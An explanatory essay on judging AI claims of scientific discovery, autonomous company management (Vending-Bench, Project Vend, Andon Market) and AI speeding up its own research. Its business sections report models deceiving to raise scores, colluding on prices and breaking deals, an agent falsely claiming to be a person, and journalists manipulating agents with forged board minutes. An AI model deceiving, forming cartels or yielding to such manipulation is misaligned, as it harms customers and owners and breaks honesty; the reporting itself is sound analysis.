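Medicine and materials science have nothing comparable to the proof checker Lean, as Hindustan Times points out. That makes it harder to establish whether a result is right and who deserves credit for it. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system. According to the New York Times article *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, a group in Copenhagen said it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude.

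If the Copenhagen account is right, people chose the question and produced much of the evidence. Claude may still have supplied the hypothesis that explained the findings, or it may have helped with a smaller part of the analysis. Anthropic's word "helped" fits both possibilities. A dated record of what the researchers told Claude, and what Claude wrote before and after, could show which happened. Such a record is just as necessary in mathematics for establishing who found a result, though it is rarely needed to establish that the result is true.

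Other laboratories have automated the physical work. The A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory uses robots to mix powders, heat them and examine the products with X-rays. Software then interprets the X-ray patterns and chooses the next recipe. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski et al., 2023) reports that the A-Lab made 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days.

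*Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman et al., 2024) examined the A-Lab's published data and concluded that the lab had made no new materials. The software had interpreted many of the X-ray patterns badly, and a large share of the supposedly new compounds were probably disordered versions of known ones. The A-Lab had automated the experiments and the analysis, but people had picked the targets, and nobody caught the errors before publication. At the reported rate of more than two successful targets a day, a fault in the analysis can produce dozens of false discoveries before a specialist looks at the first.

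### Discovering new physics

Sam Altman hopes that AI will make breakthroughs in novel physics, according to Windows Central's *Sam Altman lays out bold vision for AGI*. In 2025 he said on Conversations with Tyler that the head of a laboratory using a future model should type in the questions her lab is struggling with, and that the model might answer "Here's an idea" or "Run this experiment". Physicists can sometimes test an idea against old data within days, but an experiment may have to wait for an instrument that nobody has built.

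The Yang–Mills proof belongs to the part of physics that needs no experiments. It builds on techniques that the mathematician Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, believes that ten mathematicians like Balaban would have finished it by the 1990s. AI systems are well suited to problems like this, where someone has found a promising approach and the main obstacle is a shortage of people able to pursue it. Developers can run as many copies of a system as their computers allow.

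But Witten does not expect the proof to change how physicists work, since they already trusted the theory. They would learn more from the unsolved half of the problem, showing that the theory predicts no massless particles. Witten sees no work like Balaban's that a system could build on there, and he guesses that a solution is "pretty far off". AI has disproved many such guesses about mathematics this year, so this one is unreliable. His reason is still useful, because it predicts that systems will do best where people have already done the groundwork.

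Other questions in physics depend on observations that nobody has made. The motions of stars and galaxies suggest that most matter in the universe is invisible, but many kinds of particle would fit the evidence so far. An AI system could work out which detector would best distinguish between them, but someone would then have to build it and wait for a signal that might not appear.

General relativity has become a popular test case because Einstein developed this theory of gravity mainly by thinking about facts that were already known. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has proposed training a model only on texts from before about 1911 and seeing whether it arrives at the theory, which Einstein completed in 1915. Those texts would give the model much of what it needed, including the 1859 finding that Newton's theory did not fully explain Mercury's orbit and the mathematics for describing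 curved spaces.

The cut-off date would determine how much of the research the model had to do. By the end of 1911, Einstein had already proposed that gravity and acceleration have equivalent effects and predicted that the Sun bends starlight. A model trained on those papers would start with the question and part of the hypothesis. With a cut-off in 1904, before even special relativity, it would have to find both itself. The instructions could give away just as much, since a request for a theory of gravity based on curved space would leave the model little to do except the mathematics.

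A success would be impressive if the instructions contained no such hints and the model chose general relativity as its best theory. Including it in a list of 10,000 candidates would not be enough, since a physicist would then have chosen it. The developers would also have to exclude later writing from the training data, such as a modern introduction to an old book. A failure would be harder to interpret, because much less text survives from before 1911 than developers now use for training, and the model might simply have had too little to learn from.

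### How much of an experiment is thinking

Even if the model succeeded, physicists would still have to test the theory. Einstein could check his equations against Mercury's orbit at once, and they explained the discrepancy. He also predicted how far the Sun bends starlight, but astronomers could test that only during a total eclipse, when stars close to the Sun become visible. Two British expeditions photographed such an eclipse in May 1919, from Brazil and an island off West Africa. One team stayed until July to photograph the same stars without the Sun nearby.

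| Work | Period | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Developing the theory | Late 1907 to November 1915 | 96 |
| Waiting for the eclipse and preparing for it | November 1915 to May 1919 | 42 |
| Taking comparison photographs and travelling home | June to August 1919 | 3 |
| Measuring the photographs and calculating the result | September to early November 1919 | 2 |

The astronomers announced the result 47 months after the theory was finished. Thinking delayed the result for only about two of those months, or 4%. The astronomers also had to plan the expeditions, but they did so while waiting for the eclipse, so faster planning would have saved no time. An AI system that did all the measuring and calculating instantly would have produced the answer in September 1919 instead of November.

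If thinking takes up a share *s* of a project's elapsed time, speeding up only the thinking can make the project at most 1/(1 − *s*) times as fast. For the eclipse test, the limit is about 1.04. Including Einstein's eight years of work on the theory raises the share of thinking to more than two thirds and the limit to about 3.2. The Navier–Stokes proof took 105 hours and required no observations, so faster agents or more agents could have shortened nearly all of it.

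In the formula, better thinking leaves the rest of the project unchanged, which is too pessimistic. A good theorist may find a test that uses existing data, as Einstein did with Mercury, or an experiment that takes a week instead of a year. A laboratory with many ideas can also test several at once. But when a question depends on a slow process or a rare event, such as the 1919 eclipse, more intelligence doesn't shorten the wait.

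## Judging whether a system runs a company

A company's profit is not enough to show that an AI system runs it. Profit does not show who made the decisions, and a shop can look profitable because it relies on unpaid help. Running a company can still look easier to judge than discovering new physics, because the feedback is quicker. Money comes in every day and the accounts reduce a year of decisions to one figure, while testing a physical theory may require waiting for an eclipse.

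### What would count

Every company needs someone to do these jobs:

- set the strategy, including what to sell and when to stop selling it
- buy stock and set prices
- hire, supervise and dismiss staff
- sign contracts and pay tax
- rescue the business when it runs out of money or makes a serious mistake

An AI system runs the company if it does these jobs or decides who will. Signing is a special case because the law generally requires the party to a contract to be a person or a registered company. The system can still count as running the company if a person signs whatever it has negotiated, but a person who reads the contract and sends it back with changes is doing part of the managing. Rescue is the easiest job to overlook because a business may need it only once a year.

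The profit has to be what remains after paying for all human help. Suppose a bakery reports a profit of $30,000, but its owner works 2,000 unpaid hours a year. If a hired manager would cost $25 an hour, the bakery loses $20,000 once the owner's work is counted. The accounts of an AI-run shop should likewise include the hours engineers spend fixing the agent's problems, as well as the cost of running the model. Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI agents by giving them businesses to manage, charges the agents for some human help. According to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), the agents were managing seven vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies, and could ask Andon Labs staff to restock or help with ordering for a fee.

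The test also has to last long enough. For a shop, a year is a sensible minimum, because it includes both the Christmas rush and the quiet months. A firm with three-year contracts needs a longer test, since it can keep earning for a while from orders that its previous managers won.

### Simulated companies

Real trials are slow, and nobody can repeat them under the same conditions, so researchers also test agents in simulations, which can run a year of trading many times.

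In Vending-Bench 2, a benchmark from Andon Labs, an AI agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year. It has to find suppliers, negotiate, set prices and deal with late deliveries and refund demands. According to Epoch AI, the score is the agent's final bank balance, averaged over five runs. Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 averaged just over $8,000 in February 2026. By July, Claude Opus 5 led with $11,182, according to TechFeed. That is about 18% of the roughly $63,000 that Andon Labs estimates a strong human strategy could reach.

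If the best balance kept growing at the rate between those two scores, it would double about once a year and reach $63,000 around the end of 2028. METR's time horizons double more than three times as fast. But two scores are a weak basis for a trend, and progress between them was uneven. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8, released in May, earned less than earlier models but behaved better. Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview had all used deception to increase their balances. A high score may partly measure willingness to deceive, which could drive away a real business's customers or get it sued.

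In the Arena version, several agents run competing machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay one another. TechFeed reports that in a round on 24 July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored about $7,400, Opus 5 about $7,000 and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, about $3,200. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) puts Opus 5 first with $11,182, but this matches its score from the solo version. According to TechCrunch, quoted in Reece (2026), all three were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle when Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. After the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14.

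Three other simulations test a wider range of management tasks. *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) gives agents a start-up with a fixed staff. The agents choose contracts and assign employees to them while the payroll grows. *CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) simulates a subscription-software company with 26 groups of customers. The agent has to infer the customers' satisfaction from cancellations, complaints and social media. *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses product and supplier data from the Chinese platforms Taobao and Tmall, and lets agents run up to four online shops at once.

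| Simulation | Starting money | Length | Best model | Other results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vending-Bench 2 | $500 | 1 year | $11,182 | Estimate for a strong human strategy: $63,000 |
| YC-Bench | $200,000 | 1 year | $1.27 million | 3 of 12 models consistently ended above the starting sum |
| CEO-Bench | $1 million | 500 days | Above $1 million in its best run | A program with fixed rules beat every model |
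| E-Commerce Bench | ¥100,000 | 1 year | ¥1.43 million | 4 of 18 models went bankrupt in some runs |

In CEO-Bench, a final balance below $1 million means the owner would have done better to leave the money in the bank. Only Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 4.8 avoided this, and none of them made a profit consistently. A program with fixed rules and no language model beat all three, but whoever wrote the rules may have known how the simulator works, while the models had to find out by trading.

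### Failures that recur

Agents often fail to use their own business experience. In YC-Bench, they can see only the last 20 turns of their history, so they have to write down anything they will need later. How much they used these notes predicted success better than anything else He and colleagues measured. In E-Commerce Bench, the agents made 8,647 repeat purchases of the same product from the same honest supplier, yet 16 of the 18 models showed no clear sign of bargaining the price down over the year. The best learner was a Qwen model from Alibaba, whose Qwen team helped build the benchmark, so independent replication would be useful.

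Agents are also easy to cheat. About a third of the contracts in YC-Bench come from clients who offer good money and then secretly increase the work until the deadline is almost impossible to meet. Half of the models accepted these contracts more often than they would have by chance, and such clients caused 47% of bankruptcies. An agent that is bad at avoiding fraud can still earn a high profit. GPT-5.6 Sol earned the most in E-Commerce Bench but came 16th of 18 at avoiding fraud. Claude Opus 4.7 was best at both bargaining and avoiding fraud but earned a middling profit. A real owner might still prefer Opus 4.7, because a large enough fraud could wipe out several years of profit.

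A good final balance can also hide broken rules. *BizAgentBench* (Zhao, Tong et al., 2026) contains 50 tasks built from the procedures of a payments company. In its simplest example, an account holds $60 and must never fall below $20. An agent that pays a $60 bill has broken the rule even if a refund arrives the next day. With such violations counted as failures, Opus 5 succeeded in 64% of attempts and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol in 61.3%. GPT-6 Sol completed 40% of the tasks in all three attempts. If its failures had been random across tasks, the figure would have been about 23% (0.613³), so some tasks must be consistently easy for it and others consistently hard. An owner could give it only the easy tasks, but a system that runs the whole company must also do the hard ones.

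### What a simulation leaves out

Simulations omit many management problems. The agents in YC-Bench, for example, cannot hire or fire anyone. A simulation also has no shoplifters or illegal contracts unless its programmers think to include them.

Markets are also hard to imitate. In Vending-Bench, a language model plays the suppliers, and Chen and colleagues object that this model may reward an agent for promises no real supplier would believe. They instead use explicit rules for almost everything, which prevents agents from profiting by persuasion alone, but agents can still learn quirks of the rules. Zeng and colleagues, whose MiniCorp simulation is also used to train agents, call this simulator overfitting. To reduce it, they compare the simulated market's responses with published studies of real markets, including how quickly sales react to a decision and who gains or loses from it.

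Real company records would help, but few are for sale. Zeng and colleagues report that Google offered $10 million for bankrupt Spirit Airlines' internal emails, messages, spreadsheets and calendars, which it planned to use partly for AI training.

### Project Vend

In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs put Claudius, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 3.7, in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers on Slack, a workplace chat service. Andon Labs staff restocked the shop and, without telling Claudius, acted as its wholesaler.

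Claudius found unusual products quickly and refused requests for dangerous ones, but it lost money. It passed up an offer of $100 for six cans of a soft drink that cost $15 online. It told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. When staff began ordering tungsten cubes as a joke, it sold them for less than it had paid. An employee questioned why it offered a staff discount when nearly every customer was on staff. Claudius then announced an end to discount codes but brought them back within days. For a while, it claimed to be a person who would deliver orders in a blue blazer.

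Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that weeks with a loss became rare in the second phase, which used the newer models Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5. The agent, Claudius, could now see what it had paid for each item, and had to check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Anthropic counts these fixed procedures among the changes that helped most. Some of the improvement came from customers growing tired of pressing Claudius for discounts.

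Anthropic also gave Claudius an AI chief executive, Seymour Cash, which was less successful. Seymour refused more than 100 requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many. Discounts fell by about 80%, while refunds tripled. Anthropic suspects that the shop made money despite Seymour's management. The two agents ran on the same model, so Seymour missed many of the same problems as Claudius. Both were ready to sign a contract that fixed the price of onions months ahead, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Claudius also offered someone a security job at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage.

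In November 2025, Anthropic let the *Wall Street Journal* newsroom try a similar machine, according to an article that To Vima republished. People at first had to approve the orders, but Claudius could later spend up to $80 by itself, according to Briefly's *Anthropic's Advanced New AI Tries to Run Vending Machine, Goes Bankrupt*. Nearly 70 journalists joined the chat. One used more than 140 messages to persuade Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine, and it then gave everything away, intending to do so for only one day. Another accused Claudius of breaking a made-up company rule about disclosing someone's identity in the chat and demanded that it stop charging, so Claudius set all prices to zero. It also bought a PlayStation 5 and a live fish, and was soon more than $1,000 in the red.

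A newer version with Seymour in charge resisted the staff's attempts to get free goods for a while. Then a journalist produced forged minutes of a board meeting that suspended Seymour's powers, both agents accepted them, and everything was free again. The newsroom was an unusually hostile place to sell snacks, since its staff were trying to break the machine and lost nothing if they succeeded. But a company that handles real money also attracts people who try to cheat it, and they have more to gain than the newsroom staff did.

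### Andon Market and the Stockholm café

An AI agent managed human employees at Andon Market, a shop that opened in San Francisco on 10 April 2026. The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026), reprinted from the *New York Times*, reports that Andon Labs signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, put $100,000 in a bank account and told an agent called Luna, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, to make a profit. Luna found contractors and painters, advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and hired three people at $22 to $24 an hour. It also ordered far too many candles, put on sale 1,000 toilet seat covers meant for the staff bathroom, and muddled the work schedule so badly that the shop closed for three days.

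The *Times* reported a loss of $13,000 after about two weeks. Good Morning America reported that Luna had spent about $15,000 on stock and sold goods for $2,000, a difference of $13,000. If both reports cover the same weeks, the published loss leaves out rent and wages and counts unsold stock as worthless. It doesn't show whether the shop could ever support itself.

Luna calculated that the shop needed to earn about $500 a day to break even, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*. Rent is $250 a day, and one employee costs at least $176 for eight hours. If Luna charges twice what it pays for its goods, it needs sales of about $850 a day, or about 30 of its $28 mugs, to cover rent and that employee. So $500 a day is enough only if it is the amount left after paying for stock.

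KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reported that Luna forecast a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. They seem to have been right. In September, five months after the opening, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) linked to an SFGate reporter's account of a shop with no customers that was losing money fast.

The previous month, Luna had dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Most managers would have acted sooner. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Luna had forgotten the policy it wrote and needed a reminder. The policy was evidently reasonable, so the failure was in remembering to apply it.

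The founders say they opened the shop to find out how such agents fail. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human Employee*, sees no clear purpose in the shop except marketing for Andon Labs. If he is right, the company has a reason to keep the shop open however much money it loses, so the shop's survival would not be evidence of good management. Publicity can also bring in customers who are more interested in meeting Luna than in buying anything.

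Less is public about the company's café in Stockholm, where the agent is called Mona. Fortune (2026) reports that when the café needed a barista, the lead agent advertised the job, read the applications, interviewed people by phone and made offers by itself. Distill Intelligence puts Mona's sales at 44,000 kronor (under $5,000) and says Mona accepted a loss on one event to gain exposure. The sales figure is of little use for estimating profit without the cost of rent, wages and supplies.

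| Trial | Published result | What people still did |
|---|---|---|
| Project Vend, first phase | A loss | Supplied the goods and restocked the shop |
| Project Vend, second phase | Few weeks with a loss | Approved purchases, restocked, stopped an illegal contract |
| *Wall Street Journal* | Over $1,000 lost, then bankruptcy | Stocked the machine, recorded deliveries, approved some orders |
| Andon Market | $13,000 lost in about two weeks | Signed the lease, obtained permits, employed the staff, handled personnel matters, served customers |
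| Stockholm café | Sales of 44,000 kronor | Made and served the coffee |

Andon Labs made one of the most important strategic decisions about Andon Market before Luna started. People chose to open the shop on an expensive street and committed it to $270,000 in rent over three years, when it had $100,000 in the bank. Andon Labs also guarantees the employees' pay, so it will have to rescue the shop if the money runs out. Lukas Petersson, one of the company's founders, describes these businesses as having no human "decision-makers", according to Fortune. That is fair for Andon Market's stock and prices, but not for its location or lease.

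In July 2026, a company called Skyfall was planning to buy an existing business and put an AI in charge of it. This could be a better test than opening a new shop, because the business would have earlier accounts for comparison. But it would also have regular customers, trained staff and established suppliers, so it might do well for months under almost any manager. To learn much from the experiment, outsiders would need the accounts for several years and a record of every time a person stepped in.

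### Why an automated firm might do better

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in a 2025 essay on fully automated firms that people focus too much on how intelligent a single AI will be. He thinks AIs have a larger advantage in being software, because a firm can copy its best worker, share everything one copy learns with all the others, and have one AI read every report.

The gain from copying could be large. Suppose a chain has 1,000 shops, and differences between managers give shop profits a standard deviation of 10% of the average. The best of the 1,000 managers would then earn about 32% more than the average one. A chain with human managers can put that manager in only one shop, but an automated chain could put a copy in every shop. It would first have to identify the best manager, though. If half of the variation in profits instead comes from luck, such as a new station next door, the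 manager of the most profitable shop is on average only 16% better than the rest. Copying therefore helps most where results are a reliable measure of skill, which is often not the case in business.

Shared learning would help with rare problems. A mistake that happens once in 1,000 days of trading would happen about once in three years at a single shop, but about once a day across a chain of 1,000 shops. If all the copies learned from each case, they would soon have encountered nearly every kind of problem. But the simulations and trials suggest that agents still can't reliably retain and apply what they learn. Luna lost track of its own rule about lateness, and most agents in E-Commerce Bench gained nothing from a year of dealing with the same suppliers. Sharing Luna's notes across a chain would have given every shop the rule without ensuring that the agents there applied it.

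In large companies, each layer of managers summarises what it hears before passing it up, and bad news tends to disappear on the way. A single system that read every report could avoid this. If 10,000 employees each wrote one page a day, it would have to read about five million words a day, or perhaps seven million tokens (the word fragments that language models process). According to TechFeed, a single run of Vending-Bench 2 uses 60 to 100 million tokens, so that amount of reading is already manageable. Considering all the reports together is harder. Anthropic and Andon Labs thought Claudius might have broken down in the newsroom because its context window, the text it can consider at once, had filled up with instructions and chat. A system could instead read the reports in batches and summarise each batch, but it would lose information much as a layer of middle managers does.

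### Local knowledge, trust and competition

A system that reads every report still lacks the information that employees leave out. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that much of the knowledge an economy depends on concerns particular times and places, and that only the people on the spot have it. Felix Johnson, an employee at Andon Market, had worked in retail for years and thought Luna's choice of stock was "very all over the place". He could see what customers picked up and put down, while Luna depended largely on messages and photographs. Cameras and sensors would close some of this gap, but employees will also keep things from a manager who might fire them for what they report. Human head offices have the same problem, which is one reason they leave decisions to branch managers. An automated firm might have to do the same, and would then lose part of the advantage of having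 one mind.

An AI manager has to decide whom to believe, and Claudius believed forged minutes. A human manager might have been fooled too, but she could have telephoned a board member. Suppliers, banks and employees in turn have to decide whether to trust a manager that may forget its promises. They want someone to answer for the firm if it breaks a contract or the law, and at Andon Market that is Andon Labs. An AI can still make the decisions, but whoever is responsible for the firm has a strong reason to keep checking them.

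Competition threatens profit even when the management is excellent. A shop with an unusually good human manager can earn more than its rivals because they can't also hire her. If the manager is a model that anyone can rent, the rivals soon have it too. The July Arena round shows how quickly profit can then start to shrink. At the agreed price of $2.15, each bottle earned 65 cents over its $1.50 cost. Sol could take customers from both rivals by cutting its price one cent, which gave them a strong reason to undercut Sol in turn. If this continues, the price falls towards $1.50 plus the cost of running the machine, and customers receive most of the benefit of better management. The owners keep a profit only where they have something that rivals can't copy, such as a better location.

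Agents might also learn to keep agreements to fix prices. Distill Intelligence reports that Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in most of its Vending-Bench runs. Such agreements would protect a company's profit at its customers' expense, and in most countries they would expose its owners to prosecution.

Profit is an awkward test of autonomy because competitors can run copies of the same AI. An AI could do every job on the list for years and still earn nothing if competing shops use the same model. A loss would show bad management only if human-run shops in the same trade were making money at the same time. That comparison isn't needed to judge the *Wall Street Journal*'s machine, which was giving away its stock. It is needed for Andon Market, and the most useful comparison would be with a shop on the same street that has the same rent and budget but a person choosing the stock.

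## Judging whether AI speeds up its own development

An AI system that did AI research perfectly would lead to better systems for shops, laboratories and AI research itself, whereas one that ran Andon Market perfectly would improve only that shop. Dates projected from METR's trend assume a fixed doubling time, which automated AI research would shorten. Faster research could also lead sooner to abilities that today's models lack, such as judgement. AI research is unusually well suited to automation because its experiments run on computers and don't have to wait for natural events.

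*Recursive self-improvement* means that AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do more of that research. Some people, including The Indian Express, use the term only for a system that designs its successor without any human help. But the loop can begin much earlier, since a tool that saves researchers an hour a day helps them build a better tool sooner. There is now fairly good evidence that AI speeds up AI research in this way. Whether the speed-up can keep growing by itself depends on how quickly the research gets harder.

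### When the loop accelerates and when it fades

Better AI contributes more work to developing the next AI. But researchers find the easy improvements first, so each further improvement takes more work. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) compares these two effects assuming a fixed stock of chips, so progress can come only from software. Software here includes training methods, model design, data and the tools around the model. Software efficiency is the amount of AI work a given set of chips can do.

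Let *r* be the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. If *A* is efficiency and *E* is total effort, then

*A* ∝ *E*^*r*

so doubling efficiency requires total effort to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*). Now suppose that AI systems do all the research. Whenever efficiency doubles, the same chips do twice as much research per month. Each doubling of efficiency therefore takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before.

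The table shows this for three rounds, with *r* = 2 and *r* = 0.5. In both cases the first doubling takes six months, Forethought's rough estimate for language models in recent years. Research per month and effort needed are relative to the first round.

| Doubling of efficiency | Research per month | Effort needed, *r* = 2 | Time, *r* = 2 | Effort needed, *r* = 0.5 | Time, *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
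| First | 1 | 1 | 6 months | 1 | 6 months |
| Second | 2 | 1.4 | 4.2 months | 4 | 12 months |
| Third | 4 | 2 | 3 months | 16 | 24 months |

Software becomes eight times as efficient after 13 months with *r* = 2 and after 42 months with *r* = 0.5. When *r* is exactly 1, every doubling takes six months. When *r* is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and with *r* = 2 the formula gives infinite efficiency after about 20 months. No real software can be infinitely efficient, so *r* would have to fall at some point, but the formula doesn't show when.

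Even a feedback loop that fades can produce a large burst of progress. Forethought expects that soon after full automation, a company could run far more AI researchers than there are leading human researchers. If that multiplied research effort by ten, the first doubling of software efficiency with *r* = 0.5 would take 0.6 months instead of six, and the next three would take 1.2, 2.4 and 4.8 months. Software would be 16 times as efficient after nine months, and progress would become slower than before automation only after that.

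Researchers can estimate *r* by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Forethought concludes that *r* is probably above 1, but the estimate is fragile. It draws on an Epoch AI analysis in which the efficiency of training language models doubled about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. If research effort doubled every year, that interval would imply an *r* between 0.86 and 2.4. The historical data therefore can't rule out an *r* below 1, in which case the loop would fade.

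### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

More recently, METR sent four researchers to Anthropic for 11 weeks, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). The researchers interviewed about 15 employees and examined benchmark scores for unreleased models, along with data on training, staffing and the use of AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that METR took no payment, though Anthropic let METR use its models for free.

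METR published its conclusions on 5 November 2026. Anthropic's benchmark index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, so one year's progress would have taken roughly two years at the earlier rate. METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

The confidence interval around the 1.9, from 1.5 to 2.8, reflects only one way of analysing the scores. Other ways give results from 1.1 to 2.9 (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR thinks this may be because Anthropic's earlier results understate how good its models were, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. If Anthropic's true pace in the baseline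 period before October 2025 was a third faster than its scores suggest, the ratio falls from 1.9 to about 1.4 without any change in the recent results.

METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If Anthropic now progresses at 1.9 times its old pace, the increase is 0.9, and AI accounts for about 0.7 of that. Without AI, the company would still progress at about 1.2 times its old pace.

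Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning because Anthropic cut material from METR's original report, which was about 100 pages long. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. METR says that much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have ended the argument, but it would have let people who don't depend on Anthropic's cooperation judge the evidence for themselves. Mother Jones quotes a sceptic who thinks the report "is missing too much".

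Anthropic has a reason to want the number to be high, because it was preparing to sell shares to the public and investors may like to hear that its research has doubled in speed. But a high number could also mean that Anthropic has met its safety policy's threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", which is a reason to want a low one. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that Anthropic meets this threshold when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who did not take part in the assessment, thinks it already has.

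In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that a private version put the central estimate just below two and called a factor above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, but agrees that catastrophic risks from them were low. The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters for the policy, but it is much smaller than the measurement uncertainty. The close agreement between Anthropic's private estimate and METR's benchmark analysis is more useful, although both used the company's own data.

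### Better AI or more inputs

Imas and Garicano instead attribute much of the acceleration to rising spending and other inputs. METR rules out one such input, faster growth in computing power for training. Anthropic's use of computing power was also growing during the slower period, and steady growth in an input doesn't explain a change of pace. Other inputs are harder to exclude. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that hiring, new data and a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted.

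The timing favours Imas and Garicano for the early months. Anthropic's scores began to rise faster around October 2025. In February 2026, Dario Amodei told Dwarkesh Patel that AI coding models gave a total speed-up of perhaps 15% to 20%, up from about 5% six months earlier. That isn't enough to double the pace of progress, so other causes must have produced most of the acceleration at first. METR agrees that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Its 80% estimate can be right only if AI became the main cause within a year while those other causes became less important. That is possible, but it makes the estimate less certain than the acceleration itself.

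The two explanations also overlap, because a company has to pay for the work of AI agents. If Anthropic spends ten times as much on running agents, an economist can correctly say that spending rose, and METR can correctly say that AI did the extra research. The distinction still matters for forecasting, because a speed-up that depends on rising spending on agents will stop increasing when that spending does, while one that comes from better models could continue on the same chips.

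Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes METR's findings as strong evidence that full automation of AI research is closer than he had thought, but only moderate evidence that progress would keep accelerating afterwards. Progress would keep accelerating only if better models supply more research labour, the extra labour adds to the total research effort even when the number of chips stays the same, and the extra effort improves the next models enough to repeat the process. METR's results bear mostly on whether AI is already supplying useful labour.

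### How a 12-fold uplift can double progress

According to The Indian Express, Anthropic employees who use its most capable internal model say that they are on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. If so, it may seem strange that progress has only doubled. The two figures are compatible if AI speeds up only some of the work. When a share *p* of the work becomes 12 times as fast and the rest stays the same,

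speed-up = 1 / (1 − *p* + *p*/12)

The overall speedup equals 2 when *p* is 55%. In a project that used to take 100 days, AI shortens 55 days of work to less than five. The other 45 days of work take as long as before, so the project takes about 50 days.

Computer engineers call this formula Amdahl's law. It also shows how much further gains in uplift would help:

| Uplift on the accelerated work | Overall speed-up if AI accelerates 55% | Overall speed-up if AI accelerates 80% |
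|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| 12 | 2.0 | 3.8 |
| 24 | 2.1 | 4.3 |
| Unlimited | 2.2 | 5.0 |

If AI continues to accelerate only 55% of the work, doubling the uplift on that work from 12 to 24 makes research just 5% faster. This would do very little to offset the growing difficulty of new discoveries, so the feedback loop would soon fade. Research can double in speed again only if AI also takes over much of the remaining 45%.

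A speed-up can therefore be large without being self-sustaining. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham wrote for METR in July 2026, separates the two questions. It introduces a paper that models how AI may accelerate AI research and whether the feedback could be strong enough to sustain the acceleration. In the table, the feedback is too weak to sustain it as long as *p* stays at 55%.

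People who expect the loop to strengthen can reply that better models raise both numbers. If the uplift rises to 24 and the accelerated share rises to 80%, research becomes 4.3 times as fast as it was without AI, more than double today's speed-up. Faster research then produces models that can take on still more of the work, and this growth in *p* would make the acceleration compound. Cotra points out that if it does compound, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year.

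The 12-fold figure comes from interviews and informal Slack polls, and may itself be too high. Todd reports that in February researchers put their median uplift from Claude Opus 4.6 at 2-fold, and that the average for Mythos Preview was 4-fold. He also reports that Ryan Greenblatt, who has studied these surveys at the non-profit Redwood Research, estimated the true increase in labour productivity at about 1.6-fold when staff reported 4-fold. If staff still overestimate by the same proportion, their true uplift is now about 5-fold, and AI would have to accelerate about 63% of the work to double the pace.

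In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt had also estimated that a genuine fourfold uplift would make AI progress about 1.75 times as fast. In the formula, this corresponds to AI accelerating 57% of the work. With the same share, a 12-fold uplift would make progress 2.1 times as fast, close to METR's estimate. A 12-fold uplift would therefore be consistent with the benchmarks, but this doesn't show that the uplift is real, because a smaller uplift on more of the work would fit them equally well.

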